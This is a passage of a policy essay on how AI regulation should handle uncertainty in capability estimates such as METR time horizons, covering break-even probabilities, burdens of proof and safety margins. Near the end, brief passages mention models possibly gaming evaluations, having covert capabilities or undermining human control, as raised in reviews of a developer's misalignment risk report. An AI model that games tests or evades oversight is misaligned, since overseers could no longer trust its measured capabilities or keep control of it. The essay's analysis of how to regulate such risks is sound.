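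### The case for each rule

Criminal law gives the accused the benefit of the doubt because punishing an innocent person is worse than failing to punish a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. German police apply a mild form of this idea by subtracting 3 km/h from a camera reading. A developer could ask for similar treatment. If officials must prove that a model is over the threshold, they can't use an ambiguous result against a company they dislike, and investors can more easily predict which models the duties will cover. This argument is much weaker when the duty is only to run more tests, since nobody is accusing the developer of anything.

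The case for precaution is that if a dangerous model escaped regulation, the people harmed would have had no say in the decision, and some of the damage would be permanent. For instance, a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. A needless test does far less harm. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, including repairs to broken tasks and checks for cheating. But if duties are expensive, precaution can hurt small developers whose models were never dangerous, and it can take safety staff away from dangerous ones.

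Direct comparison has the advantage that a developer, an official and a journalist can all apply it to a published estimate and get the same answer, without arguing about how to calculate the interval. Analysts do disagree about METR's intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the intervals widen by 14 percent when the calculation includes the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact.

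But the estimate also depends on debatable choices. In March, METR published a review of its modelling assumptions in which other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. A reduction of that size would turn 16 hours into 10.4, and direct comparison would then exempt Mythos Preview. The law could avoid this dispute by fixing the tasks and the curve in advance, but both would need updating every few months.

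### The break-even probability

The choice between the rules depends on how costly each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a model is above the threshold. Let N be the cost of imposing the duty on a model that is below it, and let M be the net loss from exempting a model that is above it. If the regulator imposes the duty, the expected loss from a mistake is (1 − p)N. If the regulator exempts the model, the expected loss is pM. Imposing the duty is the better choice when

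pM > (1 − p)N, which means p > N/(N + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the break-even probability is one half. Direct comparison uses the same cutoff whenever the estimate is the median of the distribution. The other two rules make sense only if one mistake is worse than the other, and a 95 percent standard of proof implies that it is 19 times worse.

For example, the duty might be to run extra security tests costing 2 million euros. For a model above the threshold, the tests would make a cyberattack causing 5 billion euros of damage one percentage point less likely, an expected saving of 50 million euros. N is then 2 million, and M is 48 million, the expected saving minus the cost of the tests. The break-even probability is 2/(2 + 48), or 4 percent, so with a probability of 81 percent the regulator should clearly require the tests for Mythos Preview.

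The one percentage point is the least certain number here, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even at a probability of 81 percent, the tests are worth their cost if they lower the chance of the attack by at least about 1 in 2,000. At only 10 percent, they would have to lower that chance by at least 1 in 250, and the regulator would need a much better idea of how well the tests work.

The value of p should also reflect evidence other than the score. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A strict rule requiring proof from test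 results alone would ignore such evidence.

### Tests, bans and fines

The break-even probability for one duty is a poor guide to the right one for another. Suppose a regulator can delay a release for three months until the developer has better safeguards. A needless delay costs 300 million euros in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. For a model above the threshold, the delay lowers the chance of the 5-billion-euro attack by ten percentage points, which is worth 500 million euros, so M, net of the delay's cost, is 200 million. For a fine, the table uses Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. The last column shows the lowest estimate that would justify each measure under a 12-hour threshold, assuming an interval with the same proportions as the one for Mythos Preview.

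| Measure | N | M | Break-even probability | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | €2 million | €48 million | 4% | 4.0 hours |
| Three-month delay | €300 million | €200 million | 60% | 13.0 hours |
| Fine | 10 units | 1 unit | 91% | 18.5 hours |

With these invented costs, a regulator would require tests for a model at 16 hours and delay its release, but would not fine the developer for releasing a model above the threshold. One threshold can therefore have three acceptance limits. Lawmakers would find these easier to defend than a single compromise limit, which would be too strict for a fine and too lenient for a test.

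A duty to test or notify also reduces the doubt. If more tests show that the model's horizon is only 9 hours, the regulator can lift the duty, and the developer has lost some money and a few weeks. A ban produces no new information by itself, so it should expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it, and the developer should be able to end it sooner by providing better evidence.

Many fines need not depend on the model's true ability, even though fines look like the clearest case for giving developers the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the regulator of any horizon estimate of 4 hours or more. A developer that gets an estimate of 16 hours and says nothing has broken the law, whether the true horizon is 10 hours or 30. The offense depends only on the estimate, just as it depends only on the reading under Alaska's breath-alcohol law. The regulator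 has to prove that the developer had the result, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the model.

The same is true if a developer releases a model after the regulator has ordered a delay. A fine depends on the true horizon only if it is for releasing a model before anyone had measured it properly. In that case, the regulator should have to prove that the horizon exceeded the threshold.

### Moving the burden of proof

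Legislators can also use a rebuttable presumption to combine the rules. The regulator proves one fact, such as an estimate above 12 hours, and the law then treats the model as above the threshold until the developer proves otherwise. The AI Act does this with training compute. A presumption has an advantage over a fixed rule because it gives the developer a reason to improve the evidence, on which an exemption depends.

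Suppose Anthropic had responded to the 16-hour estimate by paying for a second test with many more long tasks, and this test gave 9 hours with an interval from 7 to 11.6. Weighting the two results by their precision, as a laboratory would with two measurements of zinc, gives a combined estimate of 9.7 hours. The probability that the model is above 12 hours falls from 81 to 4 percent. But if both tests used the same human completion times, an error in those times would affect both results, and the true probability could be a good deal higher.

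The legislator also has to decide how much proof the developer needs. If the developer only has to show that the model is more likely below the threshold than above it, a combined estimate of 11.9 hours is enough. If the developer has to show that the probability of being above it is at most 5 percent, the estimate has to be below about 9.9 hours, given the precision of the combined result. How strict a presumption is therefore depends on the standard of proof. A high standard is reasonable for a light duty such as notification, because imposing it needlessly does little harm, but a developer facing a long ban should need less proof.

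Developers should carry the burden of proof mainly because they have the evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who had to prove from public material that Anthropic had crossed a threshold would have had very little evidence to use. A developer trying to rebut a presumption could show the regulator the full data in confidence.

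Developers could also argue that the tests exaggerate what a model can do in practice. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used published data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At a success rate of 80 percent, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. This would be good evidence against a threshold meant to show when AI can replace office workers. It would be weaker evidence against a threshold meant to show when a model can carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker can usually check whether an exploit works, and METR's tasks also have checkable answers.

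### Safety margins in current practice

The EU and some AI companies already make developers bear part of the doubt. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers that sign its safety chapter must define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities and decide whether each risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, capability gains after the assessment and safeguards that people get around.

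The Code requires a margin appropriate to the risk but does not specify its size, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions. This requirement applies only to models already in the class with systemic risk. The compute test for that class compares a model's compute directly with the threshold, so European practice applies shared risk when deciding whether a model belongs in the class and precaution once it does.

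As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required those safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models, so it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It called the decision provisional and left open removing the safeguards if further work showed that they were unnecessary.

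The break-even calculation helps explain this decision. The safeguards protected the model's weights against theft and blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, so even if they were unnecessary, most customers would hardly have noticed them. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Neither decision shows what a company would do if precaution meant holding back a profitable model for a year.

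A margin can also allow for growth in capability over a set period. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether further development would still pose a low risk under an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. A developer that applied this margin to a 12-hour threshold would have to act once the estimate reached 3.8 hours. METR added that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, which no margin derived from the trend would cover.

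Anthropic's practice has changed since 2025. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case for low risk on a series of claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also describes new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that writes its own thresholds can deal with a doubtful case by redefining the threshold, which a driver or a car manufacturer cannot do.

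In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic would therefore pass under a rule based on the best estimate but fail under one that required it to prove that the risk was low. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

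METR took a similar position on a capability threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Plausibility is far short of proof, but it is arguably enough for an early warning, because waiting for proof would make the warning late.

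The measurements behind that review also show how close such cases can be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a legal duty began at twice the earlier rate, the probability of being over the threshold would be about one half. A regulator using direct comparison might have to decide the case on the second decimal place.

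### Two objections

Critics of precaution can object that, with intervals this wide, it would cover almost every capable model. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it added to its list in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the upper end of the interval is 3.4 times the estimate, as for Mythos Preview, it is 7.8 hours, and the 12-hour duty does not apply. If it is 5.5 times the estimate, as for Claude Opus 4.6, it is 12.6 hours, and the duty applies. Adding the six-month margin makes the rule much stricter, because dividing 12 hours by 3.4 for the interval and by 3.2 for the margin leaves 1.1 hours, about the level of the best models in March 2025.

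The two margins cover different risks, so using both does not count the same uncertainty twice. But if a 12-hour threshold applies from 1.1 hours, nobody can tell from it which models the legislators were worried about. Such a rule would be hard to defend under the AI Act, whose extra duties are meant for models that match the most advanced ones. This objection is much weaker if the duty is only to send a notice. It is strong if the duty is expensive, but in that case the break-even probability would not justify so much precaution anyway.

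Giving developers the benefit of the doubt has a worse defect, because it rewards poor testing. Suppose a model's estimate is 20 hours, with an interval as wide as the one for Mythos Preview. The lower end is then 10.6 hours, and a rule that requires proof that the model exceeds the threshold exempts it. If the developer pays for more long tasks and this raises the lower end to 15 hours, the model loses its exemption.

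Precaution has the opposite effect. A developer with an estimate of 6 hours and an interval that extends up to 20.6 hours has to comply. If better testing brings the upper end down to 9 hours, the duty no longer applies. This is a strong reason to prefer precaution wherever the developer does the testing, but it concerns only the width of the interval. Weak elicitation lowers the estimate itself, which helps the developer under every rule.

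### A cap on uncertainty

Comparing the score directly with the threshold, while capping the uncertainty allowed in the measurement, could answer both objections. OIML and UKAS use this rule for ordinary measurements. Poor testing would no longer exempt a model, and a model far below the threshold would not have duties merely because its uncertainty interval was wide.

For time horizons, the cap would have to limit the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. METR found in March that the choice of tasks alone often shifts an estimate by a factor of 2 in either direction, so a maximum ratio of 4 would be demanding but not absurd. Mythos Preview would fail it with a ratio of 6.5 (55/8.5), as would Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Reducing the uncertainty from a factor of 2 in either direction to a factor of 1.5 would require about three times as many suitable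 tasks, assuming that the uncertainty falls with the square root of their number.

The cap need only apply when the interval includes the threshold. If the whole interval is above 12 hours, nobody has to know whether the true horizon is 30 hours or 100. This exception matters because evaluators find it hardest to put an upper limit on the horizons of the best models, which are also the most obviously over the threshold.

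Long tasks are also slow and expensive to time, because a human expert has to spend days on each one. According to Faisal, most of the human completion times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. An evaluator under pressure to meet a cap could add dozens of long tasks with guessed lengths. The extra tasks would narrow the interval, but the result might be no more accurate.

A cap on the stated interval would not reveal that kind of error. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lowering Mythos Preview's horizon by that factor would reduce the estimate from 16 hours to 7, and the probability that it is above 12 hours from 81 to 19 percent. There is also an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the times of people who finished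 a task. Taking the failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A rule with a cap would therefore also have to specify how evaluators determine the human times.

The same ratio can also reflect a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on where it falls on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A cap of 4 to 1 would be very hard to meet around a threshold of 10 minutes, where a tiny difference in ability changes the horizon a lot. Around 12 hours, the main problem is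 the shortage of long tasks.

The law also has to specify what happens when a result is too uncertain to meet the cap. If the developer is exempt in the meantime, it again benefits from poor testing. If the full duty applies, the rule is in effect precautionary, and developers may be unable to escape the duty because even METR can't measure the best models precisely enough. A reasonable compromise is to treat the assessment as incomplete and impose only the duties to notify and to keep testing. The regulator could order a delay if the break-even calculation justified it on the available evidence. A developer that then refused to pay for better tests would keep its duties, while one that had used the best tests available could ask the regulator to decide on the evidence as a whole.

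All of this depends on an agreed way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that developers' training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. A regulator can't set a maximum for an uncertainty that nobody knows how to calculate, but it could require developers to publish the evidence behind their judgements, so that outside researchers could look for errors and start to develop methods for measuring the risk.
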